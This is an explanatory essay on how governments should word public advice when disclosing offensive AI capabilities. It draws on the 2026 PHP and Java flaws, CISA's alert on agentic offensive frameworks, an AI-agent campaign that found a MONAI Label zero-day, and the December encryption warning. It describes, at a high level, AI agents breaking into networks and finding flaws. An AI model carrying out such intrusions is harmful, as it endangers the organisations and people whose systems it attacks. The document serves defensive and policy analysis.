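# What Public Guidance Should Accompany a Government Disclosure of Offensive AI Capability

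## What a capability disclosure is and who has to act on it

A capability disclosure is a public statement by a government that AI systems can do something that would help a person attack computers, codes or people. This ability is called an offensive AI capability. Examples include finding an unknown flaw in widely used software and working through a company's network without human help. Governments usually attach advice to the statement, most often in an advisory, which is an official notice that describes a threat or weakness and how to respond to it.

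Such statements became frequent in 2026. In June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies, the government bodies that advise on computer security in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, issued a joint call to prepare for AI that finds and exploits flaws faster than before. In *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), published by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, the centre's head, Catriona Robinson, told organisations to expect significantly more vulnerabilities and incidents. Urgent notices about PHP and Java, two of the most widely used programming languages, followed in the autumn. On 2 December US agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use.

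Attackers may need very little skill to benefit. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, described using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites use. He found it in six hours and reported it. This is only one case, and a plugin is probably a much easier target than PHP itself, but a criminal who found the flaw the same way would not have reported it.

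### Three things a government may disclose

A government can disclose a named weakness, a measured ability or an attack that has already happened. Advice that suits one of these can be useless for another.

A named weakness is a particular flaw in particular software. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP released a fix for two flaws that let an attacker take over a web server without a password. PHP runs on nearly 70% of websites, according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026). The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) issued an advisory that day telling organisations to list their systems that depended on PHP, install the fix, and take a system offline if they could not update it at once. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave the four version numbers that contained the fix, according to *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*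 (gHale, 2026). With advice this specific, an administrator knows what to do that day and can check when it is done.

A measured ability gives organisations nothing so definite to act on. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model had taken over a simulated company network in a test with no active defenders. No patch exists for that, and taking a web server offline in response would make no sense. AISI recommended regular updates, access controls, sound configuration and logging, all of which organisations should have had already. The finding is a reason to put these in place sooner and perhaps to spend more on them.

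When attackers have already used AI, some readers of a disclosure may already have an intruder in their network. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert of 30 November, reported "numerous incidents" in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. Agentic offensive frameworks are programs that use AI agents to carry out the stages of a break-in. The alert repeated the standard advice on patching and access, then added steps for an attack that is under way or close. It advised readers to watch for sudden bursts of activity and disabled security tools, keep logs where an intruder cannot alter them, rehearse the response, and decide in advance who may shut a system down. It also said that the attackers' speed and scale had changed, but not their methods or targets, which helps security teams judge whether their existing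 defences are still useful.

One event can produce more than one kind of disclosure. *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a campaign in which an attacker gave AI agents a list of university servers in East Asia and told them to break in. Most of the campaign failed, including about 16 hours spent on one database and more than 30,000 password combinations tried on another server. On a third server, the agents examined MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, and went from mapping the program to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. Amazon published an account of the attack on 20 November. Three days later, CISA added the MONAI Label flaw to its catalogue of weaknesses that attackers are exploiting and gave federal agencies until 26 November to patch it. A hospital running MONAI Label needed the CISA listing more than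 Amazon's report of the attack, because the listing concerned a named weakness.

### Who holds the findings

Many of these findings begin outside government. Calif, a security firm, found one of the PHP flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, found both independently, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a statement the company issued when the fix came out. Government joined later. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, set out the five-stage process that OpenAI drew from the episode:

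1. The software's maintainers and their technical partners confirm the flaw and build and test a fix.
2. Affected organisations get a head start.
3. The group brings in government.
4. Maintainers widen the circle to more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch ships, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

For PHP, the third stage involved two White House bodies, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence", or SI, is the term US agencies now use for AI) and the Office of the National Cyber Director, along with CISA and partners abroad. Maintainers make the final decision on who is told early, so an agency may have to prepare public advice about a flaw it did not discover, on someone else's timetable.

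Other findings come from government's own work. AI safety institutes, such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, run capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do under stated conditions. Cyber agencies learn from the victims they help, and some also work with the models directly. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, uses frontier models and consults their providers. The FBI collects reports of intrusions, and its director has named faster reporting as an aim of Countershift, the bureau's six-step programme for organisations under threat (quoted in Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). Intelligence agencies also have sources that nobody else has.

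Much of this knowledge stays restricted because sharing it would create information hazards. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines these as risks that arise from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". False alarms can also do damage, but the paper sets them aside. It distinguishes hazards by who gains from the information. An enemy hazard arises when an enemy learns something and becomes more dangerous, and governments classify information largely to prevent this. Companies use patents, non-disclosure agreements and physical security against competitiveness hazards, in which a rival firm learns something that makes it a stronger competitor.

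Government secrecy and commercial confidentiality both limit what an agency can tell the public. NSA gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, so a weakness it might warn the public about could also be one its own codebreakers want to use, and a detailed warning might show an adversary how the agency found out. NSA also restricts some finished guidance to holders of a defence department access card. This includes an "FOUO" (for official use only) version of a paper on website certificates, a label that suggests there is a less sensitive version for everyone else. Companies limit access to their strongest security models, and a safety institute that tests an unreleased model has to work with a firm that does not want competitors to learn much about it. Agencies also sometimes decline to answer questions. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state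 agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA, when asked, would not say how many federal agencies the AI-assisted break-ins had hit.

### How a flaw becomes public

The MONAI Label flaw was a zero-day when the agents found it. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. Until the maker releases a patch that removes the flaw, users have to rely on mitigations, which only reduce the harm it can do. They can, for example, disconnect the server or add a filter that blocks malicious traffic before it reaches the program.

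Most well-meaning people who find a zero-day follow coordinated disclosure. They first tell those who can fix it, then tell the public after an agreed delay, called the embargo. TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026) reports that in the Java case, Calif told Oracle, Java's owner, about the flaws in October, then worked with Five Eyes agencies while Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft helped coordinate fixes. Oracle released its patch and CISA published its notice on the same day in November.

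An embargo gets harder to keep as more people join it, but those left out start late. OpenAI's approach, as Zorz described it, is to weigh an organisation's protective role, the time it needs and its ability to keep sensitive material safe, then give each participant only what its job requires. One might get network logs with signs of an intrusion, and another a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break in. The PHP group kept its secret from August until the week of the release. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, considered the effort a model in some ways but wrote that the process "broke down" at the critical moment. Kelly (2026), in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*, reported that a working exploit had appeared online before the fixes did.

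### Who has to act

Only software makers can remove a flaw from a product, and they need every available detail as early as possible. A public advisory is the wrong way to reach the maker of the flawed code, who should have known about the flaw for weeks by then, but it does matter to firms that build that code into their own products. NSA warned PHP users that other vendors might still have patches to come. Some makers are large companies like Oracle, but much of the internet's open-source software depends on volunteers, as Sabin noted.

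Operators of critical systems, such as banks, hospitals, airlines and power companies, can install patches, divide their networks so that a break-in does not spread, and disconnect what they cannot protect. They have skilled staff, but they also have old systems and downtime is expensive, so they need to know what to fix first. For the Java flaw, CISA told organisations to start with machines that face the internet and to look for copies of Java bundled inside other companies' applications (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*). The second step is easy to overlook and takes work. Their executives are a separate audience. The Five Eyes leaders asked them to understand the risk, put basic security first, give their security chiefs authority and money, and stay involved as the guidance changes.

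A small firm may not know what PHP is, let alone which version its website runs. It may also have no employee who can follow an instruction to inventory "hardware/software services". Often the useful step is to call the hosting company, and an advisory could give the exact question to ask. For the general threat, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre runs Cyber Essentials, a scheme that helps organisations guard against common online attacks, whether or not they involve AI.

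Households can do the least. They can turn on automatic updates, use a second login step beyond the password, and be wary of messages that exploit the news. They can't patch a shop's web server, even though the shop may lose their data. Telling them "you don't need to do anything about this today" is also guidance, and it saves them pointless effort. NSA keeps its advice for ordinary users on home working and general network security on a separate page from its technical advisories, which seems right as long as someone directs households there.

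Researchers can check a government's claim, look for related flaws and write tools that detect attacks. They want more detail than any other public audience, but a public notice can't give it to them without giving it to everyone. A government can get around this by consulting a few researchers before it publishes. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared its results with outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing its work on attacks against lattice cryptography, a family of methods that protects sensitive data.

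### Detail that helps both sides

The central problem is that the details that make advice usable may also help an attacker. Guidance that names a vulnerable program helps administrators find it on their machines, but it also lets criminals look for it there. Guidance that describes the signs of a break-in also shows intruders what to hide. OpenAI wrote in its account of the PHP response, "Even limited details can reveal a vulnerability."

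Bostrom's distinction between data, idea and attention hazards helps identify what a disclosure gives away. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as working attack code. An idea hazard comes from the general idea, which may be all a competent person needs, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to make others try it. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a known danger and so shows an adversary where to look. Deleting the code from an advisory addresses the data hazard but leaves the other two. For example, a government cannot announce that AI has found a serious flaw in PHP without drawing attention to PHP.

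Defenders had little time after the PHP fix. CISA had seen no exploitation when it issued its first notice on Wednesday 21 October. Kelly reported that an exploit was already online, which is hard to reconcile with *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026), where experts played down the danger of mass attacks that week because nobody had a viable exploit. By Sunday several experts had worked out how to exploit the flaws, and on Monday CISA added the flaws to its catalogue, which counts attempted attacks as well as successful ones. This does not prove that the official advice taught attackers anything, since they could study the patch itself. Without the version numbers, many administrators would not have known what to do.

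Withholding details can also do harm. When the December encryption warning came with few details, experts had to explain that they saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly to new algorithms, as Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*. Secrecy can also help attackers. Bostrom observed that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable and try harder to find it.

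## The encryption warning of December 2026

AI companies had found particular weaknesses in encryption, but US agencies did not name the encryption in their warning of 2 December 2026. The earlier PHP and Java notices had identified a product to look for and come with a patch. This time, the agencies gave only a general description and told readers to speed up a replacement programme that many organisations had planned to spread over years.

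### What the agencies want replaced

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. A digital signature lets a computer check who issued a message or program and whether anyone has altered it since. Together they protect bank logins, phone calls and software updates. A browser and a bank's server start out with no shared secret, so they use public-key cryptography to agree on a key, then encrypt the rest of the exchange with it. The two most common public-key methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, each depend on a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. With RSA, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in any useful time. A large enough quantum computer could reverse both kinds of calculation, but nobody has built one yet.

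Post-quantum cryptography replaces RSA and elliptic curves with methods that rest on different mathematics. NSA requires a set of algorithms called CNSA 2.0 for national security systems, which include classified and military networks. According to conference slides from March (Stern, 2026), the set keeps AES-256, an established cipher, and adds two forms of lattice cryptography, ML-KEM-1024 for agreeing keys and ML-DSA-87 for signatures. To switch, an organisation has to find every use of the old methods, update the software at both ends of each connection, replace the certificates that authenticate its websites and staff, and buy new equipment where the old cannot be updated.

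Many organisations had started before December because of "harvest now, decrypt later", in which an adversary records encrypted traffic and keeps it until they can read it. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer interviewed in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), said this mainly endangers information that must stay secret for a long time. Signing in to a bank account is much less exposed because the recorded exchange is worth little a few years later.

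### Four days of statements

In recent months, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and the companies reported them to the US government. The public first learned of this on 5 December, from a joint statement by the two companies (Anthropic, 2026).

On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography. Around midday in London on 2 December, Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had advised organisations to keep migrating on the existing timetable.

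A few hours later NSA issued a press release and a technical advisory, "Immediate Actions to Push Toward Post-Quantum". That day it also published a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). Late that evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle posted a message on social media supporting the guidance, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

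On 3 December the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, briefed journalists. NIST (2026), the US agency responsible for the post-quantum standards, posted a short statement at about 5:30 p.m. Washington time the same day. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI followed two days later.

### What they disclosed and what they kept back

The agencies disclosed very little on 2 December. NSA wrote of "recent discoveries" affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In the joint statement, which NSA also published, the agencies said that frontier AI models could now solve some previously unsolved problems in mathematics, with consequences for cryptography. This news comes in the fifth paragraph, after passages on American leadership in technology and the government's long partnership with industry.

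The next day, Whitehouse added that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He referred questions about who had made it, and why the details were secret, to NSA.

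NIST named no algorithms either. It wrote that it had assessed the research "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, pointed out that the quoted phrase appears to refer to the published lattice papers, in which case readers can learn nothing about the secret findings from NIST's confidence.

The companies gave the fullest account. They wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms. They had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, so the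 silence of the first three days was at least partly a joint decision.

PHP's maintainers could correct their code, but a weakness in a method's mathematics remains even when a program carries out the method perfectly. The only full remedy that guidance can offer is to stop using the method, and until then an organisation can only use mitigations. The companies also left it unclear whether they had found the same weakness or different ones.

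### Instructions for different readers

NSA gave by far the most detailed instructions. Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems* reproduces the whole press release, in which NSA asked the owners and operators of national security systems to list the public-key algorithms and signatures they rely on, including those that check firmware, the built-in software that runs a device. It wanted firmware signatures handled early, because a device may never be able to change the method it uses to check its own updates. It also asked operators to write CNSA 2.0 into purchasing contracts, plan to replace hardware where necessary, and ensure that systems have enough memory and processing power for future algorithms.

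In a more detailed technical advisory, NSA told operators to sort through equipment they cannot patch and to move connections to TLS 1.3, a recent version of the protocol that secures web traffic (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). It also told them to find and remove several cryptographic methods not approved for national security systems, including some common on websites, in software signing and in cryptocurrencies, according to Matishak and Martin. NSA did not call those methods broken, though outsiders soon read the list as a clue to what the companies had found. For systems that cannot change yet, NSA suggested that larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, might serve as a stopgap.

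The table sets the statements next to each other.

| Statement | Intended readers | What to do | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA press release and advisory, 2 December | Owners, operators and vendors of national security systems | List old methods, remove unapproved ones, buy CNSA 2.0 products, plan for equipment that cannot take updates | "Immediately accelerate" |
| ONCD, NSA and CISA joint statement, 2 December | Industry, especially technology firms and critical infrastructure | Work with government to upgrade digital infrastructure | "Expeditiously" |
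| Eight technology companies, 2 December | Organisations in general | Adopt NIST's post-quantum standards | "As soon as possible" |
| NCSC statement and briefing, 2 and 3 December | UK organisations, above all those with sensitive data or critical systems | Follow the existing UK timetable | Highest-priority systems by the end of 2030 |
| NIST statement, 3 December | Public and private sectors | Speed up planned transitions, starting with high-risk systems | "Aggressively accelerate" |
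| Anthropic and OpenAI joint statement, 5 December | Everyone | Take the steps NSA laid out | Their own systems by the first half of 2027 |

The NSA wrote its instructions for people who run classified networks, and the companies then recommended them to everybody. A hospital or a chain of shops can use some of the list, such as the inventory, but it has no duty to buy CNSA 2.0 products and may not know what they are. The NCSC's advice was closer to what an ordinary organisation could use. Otto quoted its chief executive, Richard Horne, who suggested adopting the NCSC's recommended TLS settings and finding out what a cloud provider plans to do, which a firm with two IT staff can ask by email.

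The NCSC also published a blog post on 3 December, *Cryptographic agility* (2026), about building systems so that one algorithm can be replaced with another without a redesign. NSA's request for spare memory and processing power has the same purpose. The advice is sensible in a year when AI has been producing new results in cryptography, but it mostly helps with an organisation's next purchase, because agility cannot be added to old equipment that the organisation has to keep.

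### Deadlines from 2027 to 2035

Most of the dates circulating that week had been set before the warning, and NSA's press release gave no date of its own. Under CNSA 2.0, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, 30 days after the advisory. Systems already in service have far longer. GuidePoint Security's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives 2035 as the target for full migration.

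Civilian federal agencies follow Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed in June 2026. Matishak and Martin reported that, for high-value assets and high-impact systems, the order set deadlines of 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for digital signatures, with 2035 as the date for finishing the whole migration. GuidePoint Security gave the key agreement deadline as 31 December 2030. Otto, however, wrote that the order moved the deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030. In a June memo, *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the White House told agencies to aim to reduce "as much quantum risk as feasible" by 31 December 2030. These sources leave it unclear whether 2030 is the deadline for the whole migration or only for its most important part. The second reading fits better with a separate 2031 date for signatures.

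The UK's timetable dates from March 2025. NCSC's *pqc migration roadmap unveiled* gave organisations until 2028 to find what needs upgrading and make a plan, until 2031 for high-priority upgrades, and until 2035 for everything else. After the US warning, the NCSC told organisations with high-value data to aim to finish the highest-priority work by 1 January 2031, effectively the end of 2030. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) noted that the NCSC had changed its tone but kept the deadline. Whitehouse explained at his briefing that the tone had changed because some people had come to treat the dates as optional, perhaps because a code-breaking quantum computer might never arrive. He thought the discovery should end that argument.

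Whitehouse also said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. That is reassuring, but a few large browsers and websites carry much of that traffic, so most organisations could still have hardly begun. The figure probably also describes how connections agree their keys, which is the easier half of the work, rather than how they check signatures. It doesn't cover factory controllers or hospital scanners that rarely connect to the public internet.

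Anthropic and OpenAI, which found the weaknesses, had planned to finish moving their own systems to newer encryption several years from now. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier still. Google had already set itself a target of 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI may well think 2030 is too late, but they are also obvious targets with a great deal to protect, and they probably have newer systems and more engineers than a water company does. Their date is therefore some evidence about the danger, but weaker evidence about what a water company should do. Official dates may also move. According to Soghoian, NIST wrote that it would soon release a more aggressive timetable for retiring the older standards.

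### "Immediately" and "not immediate"

On 2 December, NSA issued its own release and a joint statement with CISA and ONCD, which seem to contradict each other on a quick reading. In the release, NSA told operators to "immediately accelerate" their migration and called the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, "a significant threat". In the joint statement, the three agencies said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. The release's headline added to the confusion by announcing that NSA "advises immediate transition", which no operator of a large network could carry out. In the text below it, NSA asked only for faster progress.

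Both messages can be true. If replacing something takes five years and the danger may arrive in five, the work has to start now. An early start is more valuable if an adversary is storing traffic or the hardware is long-lived. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) quotes the security writer Ryan Hurst: "Equipment bought today may still be running in twenty years." A device bought this month with the wrong signature method built in could be a problem until someone throws it away. NSA's release only hinted at this reasoning when it urged organisations to move "before outdated systems can be exploited".

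The words "immediate and widespread" also leave a gap, because they rule out only a threat that is both. They are consistent with an attack that only a wealthy government could mount today, against a few chosen targets. Whitehouse's remarks were easier to interpret. He said that there was no immediate threat, that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, and that it would remain "the domain of national security". A bank could act on that, because it would know whom to worry about. If only governments can exploit the weakness, that may also explain why NSA was much more insistent with the operators of classified networks than the NCSC was with British business, since those operators have to keep out foreign intelligence services in particular.

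The NCSC also had some trouble with tone. It titled its response to the American advisory NCSC "advises urgent action on migration", but Horne recommended "a measured approach" for most users and systems. That morning, organisations had read that they should carry on as planned. The underlying advice, to follow the timetable and put the most important systems first, was fairly consistent throughout, but someone who saw only the headlines could not have known that.

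### The mix-up with the lattice papers

NSA's warning concerned secret findings about encryption methods that organisations should stop using, but many people took it to be about Anthropic's papers of 30 November. Those papers concern lattice cryptography, which underlies the methods that should replace the old ones. A reader who confused the two might conclude that the replacements were the weak ones and put off the migration that every agency was asking for.

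Anthropic said its published results had no practical consequences for today's security systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some lattice methods. Outside cryptographers who reviewed the papers also saw no threat to cryptography in use. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) explained the main result for a general audience in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*. Against a large enough quantum computer, the post-quantum algorithms gain less strength from very large keys than cryptographers had thought, but nobody would use keys that large.

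Rumours had led people to expect bad news before the papers appeared. Drudge Retort's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) includes a post from 30 November in which WIRED responded to "doomsday rumors" by saying that Anthropic's forthcoming work appeared to affect future systems, not the encryption in wide use. Two days later, NSA announced a problem with encryption currently in use, without naming a company or mentioning the papers. Readers who remembered WIRED's post could have thought that NSA was correcting it.

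Specialist reporters also struggled to tell whether NSA's push was connected to Anthropic's disclosures about the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto presented the push as following those disclosures. Matishak and Martin wrote that the connection was unclear and noticed two reasons to doubt it: NSA had referred to "companies" in the plural, and it had left the lattice-based standards unchanged in its guidance. NIST then opened its statement by referring to "recent reports from Anthropic and the NSA", which linked the two stories again.

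By then some people had already distinguished the discovery from the lattice papers. *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kelley, 2026), a post for database administrators, listed the papers as unrelated on the morning of 3 December. Whitehouse said that day that the discovery was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's research. The two companies confirmed the distinction on 5 December. Stating it in NSA's release would have prevented much of the confusion and given an attacker very little, since the agency was already telling operators to adopt lattice methods.

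Because the recommended remedy is called "post-quantum", much of the coverage mistook the news for a warning about quantum computers. Paoletto, for instance, spent much of an explanation for general readers on what such machines might one day do. The new development was that AI had found something in the mathematics, and officials had not said whether an attack would need a quantum computer. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name.

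### Alarm, retreat and advice for ordinary users

Prince did more than anyone to set the public mood. After Cloudflare received a briefing, he wrote on X: "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it." He called the matter "a big deal", said he could not yet give all the details, and told readers to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves (posts collected in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Those cover most of the public-key cryptography on the internet. The assumption is cautious and workable for a company deciding what to replace, but it was frightening for everyone else, coming from someone who plainly knew more than he could say.

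Prince soon softened his first post. Kelley quoted him as writing "We're not doomed" and as saying that the researchers had behaved responsibly. In a later post, which Shostack described as walking back the first, Prince told people to follow the NSA guidelines. That advice didn't help most of his readers much, because NSA had written the guidelines for national security systems, and Shostack found them "not very clear". Shostack gave ordinary companies more practical advice, which was to stop maintaining custom cryptographic code, rely on what comes with the operating system or platform, and get rid of TLS 1.0, a very old version of the protocol.

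According to Soghoian, former NSA official Rob Joyce tried to calm people down, writing on LinkedIn that they were reading too much into the advisories and that the migration was a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. Soghoian worried that if people panicked, they would replace encryption in a hurry, without the years of planning and testing that governments and companies put into their fixes for the year 2000 date problem. A rushed replacement would cost more and could take down important systems.

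It is hard to tell how many people acted on the warning. Tsai noted a CoinDesk report that four bitcoin wallets, untouched since the network's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins to newer and more secure types of address within hours of it. The timing suggests a connection, but nobody has said why the owners moved them. Security vendors recommended an early start, as they probably would have without the warning. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, one of the vendors, told Otto that the work will be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organisations without the money or staff to move quickly.

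NSA's press release gave no instructions for households. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published some on 3 December, about two hours before NIST posted its statement. EFF's advice, written by Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, called the news "a big deal, but not the end of the world". It told people to keep their software up to date, so that they get better algorithms as soon as possible, and to use unique passwords and two-factor authentication. Unique passwords do not repair a weak algorithm, but if one service becomes less secure, they make it harder for an attacker to use what leaks from it to get into the others.

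Whitehouse gave much the same message at his briefing. He said the public generally "should not worry about their bank account security", and that people who use reputable services and devices with automatic updates will get the improvement without doing anything. Persichetti similarly told Paoletto that individuals have nothing to do because they are not designing the systems. That answer is slightly too generous, because people whose phones no longer receive updates will not get the new algorithms and need to hear that the fix is a newer phone.

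## Deciding whether to disclose, and when

A government that learns of an offensive AI capability can keep silent, tell only those who can fix the problem, warn the public without details, or publish everything it knows. It can also move from one course to another. In the PHP case, those who knew spent about two months telling only people who could help, then told everyone on the day of the fix.

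Silence makes sense when nobody can repair the weakness and nobody else is likely to find it. A warning would then give attackers a reason to look for it without giving defenders anything they could do. Governments also keep silent because they want to use a weakness themselves. Rob Joyce, the former NSA official who urged calm in December, defended keeping some flaws secret in a 2017 White House post, when he was the White House cybersecurity coordinator. He wrote that this let the government act against "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise go undetected. Other users of the software bear the risk, and they can't object because they don't know about it.

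Private notice works best when a few people can fix the weakness for everyone. Microsoft can send a Windows update to a vast number of computers, so telling Microsoft alone achieves most of the benefit of telling the public, and attackers learn nothing until the patch is out. A weakness in encryption is harder to handle this way, because no company can withdraw RSA from use everywhere. If the disclosure concerns a measured ability, such as an AI system's skill at breaking into networks, private notice can do little more than persuade the system's maker to limit who uses it.

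A public warning without details suits repairs that many organisations have to make for themselves, as long as they can start without knowing exactly what is wrong. The December encryption warning met that condition. Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, sped up their moves to newer encryption in response, according to a Reuters report published as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The warning was also expensive for owners of Bitcoin, which relies on digital signatures and lost more than 20% of its value, according to Wheatley's *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (2026). They could not tell whether their coins were at risk, and some presumably sold to be safe.

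Full publication is the best choice once most people have the fix, or once attackers already have the details. Outsiders can then check the claim, search for related flaws and build tools to detect attacks. Anthropic published its lattice papers in full, and within days outside cryptographers could tell everyone that the results threatened nothing in use. When findings are kept secret, only the small group that knows them can assess the threat.

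### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Since 2010 the US government has used the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal a flaw it knows of or keep it for intelligence use. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. The NSA led the process at first. After Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed much of the agency's spying, the White House's National Security Council took over to give agencies concerned with defence a stronger voice, according to Nextgov's *Government’s Zero Days Arsenal is in the Dozens* (2016). The White House published a charter for the process in November 2017, after critics had alleged that major attacks exploited flaws the government had withheld, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

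The charter is the US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). Under it, agencies should disclose a flaw unless they have "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. The process runs as follows:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, not yet public, reports it to a secretariat that NSA runs and recommends either disclosing it or restricting it.
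2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with a stake have five business days to agree or object. If any object, they and the agency that reported the flaw have seven business days to settle the matter.
4. If they can't, the Equities Review Board decides, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a vote. An agency that disagrees can take the case to the National Security Council.
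5. After a decision to disclose, the government tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. After a decision to restrict, the board looks at the flaw again every year.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Office of Management and Budget, and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury. The Defense delegation includes NSA and the military's Cyber Command, and the Justice delegation includes the FBI. NIST has no seat of its own, but it is part of Commerce.

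The longest list of criteria concerns defence. Members consider how widely people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely an adversary is to find it, whether users can protect themselves without a patch, and how many would install a patch if the maker released one. They also consider whether attackers would study the patch and attack anyone slow to install it, as they did with PHP. They weigh these concerns against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, and ask whether another method could serve the same purpose. They also consider the damage to relations with industry and other countries if it came out that the government knew about the flaw.

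The board has options between telling the maker about a flaw and keeping quiet. It can let agencies send out mitigations without describing the flaw, tell allied governments in secret, limit how American agencies use the flaw, or inform the maker indirectly. NSA's December advisory looks much like the first option, because it told operators to remove certain methods without explaining why, but nobody has said whether the findings went through the process.

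Some flaws never come before the board for a decision. Agreements with foreign governments or private companies may limit what the US can disclose, and there is an exemption for sensitive operations. The details are in a classified annex. Agencies report these flaws to the board's chair, and the other members learn only how many there are. Flaws that security researchers or incident responders already mean to disclose quickly also skip the process.

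### Does the process favour secrecy?

In his December post, Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, argued that the process favors secrecy and probably does not apply to attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He also asked whether NSA already knew of the weaknesses that the AI companies found, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. If it did, he argued, an earlier disclosure could have spared everyone a rushed migration.

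From the published figures, the US government appears to keep relatively few software flaws secret. NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its review, and Nextgov reported an estimate that the government held only dozens of zero-days in total. An official quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) said the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities" through disclosure.

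The 91% figure is only weakly reassuring, though, because it comes from NSA itself, counts a trivial flaw the same as a devastating one, and doesn't show whether NSA used a flaw for years before disclosing it. The classified exemptions matter more. A rule that favours disclosure has little effect on flaws that most of the board never sees, and a company whose customers would suffer from an attack has no seat on the board. Soghoian's charge fits the exemptions better than the rule itself, but nobody outside the government can tell how many flaws the exemptions cover.

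His point about mathematics is mostly right, I think one would have to say, on the charter's wording.

The charter covers vulnerabilities "in information systems and technologies". A bug in a program that implements RSA plainly counts, but a government lawyer could reasonably conclude that a faster way to factor large numbers is a mathematical discovery and not a flaw in any system. Most of the procedure is also designed for products whose maker can issue a patch. One clause supports the opposite reading, because it requires anyone in government who finds a vulnerability in an NSA-approved cryptographic function to report it to NSA, which must then submit it to the process. That clause could cover a mathematical attack, but NSA, which also breaks codes, would decide whether it does.

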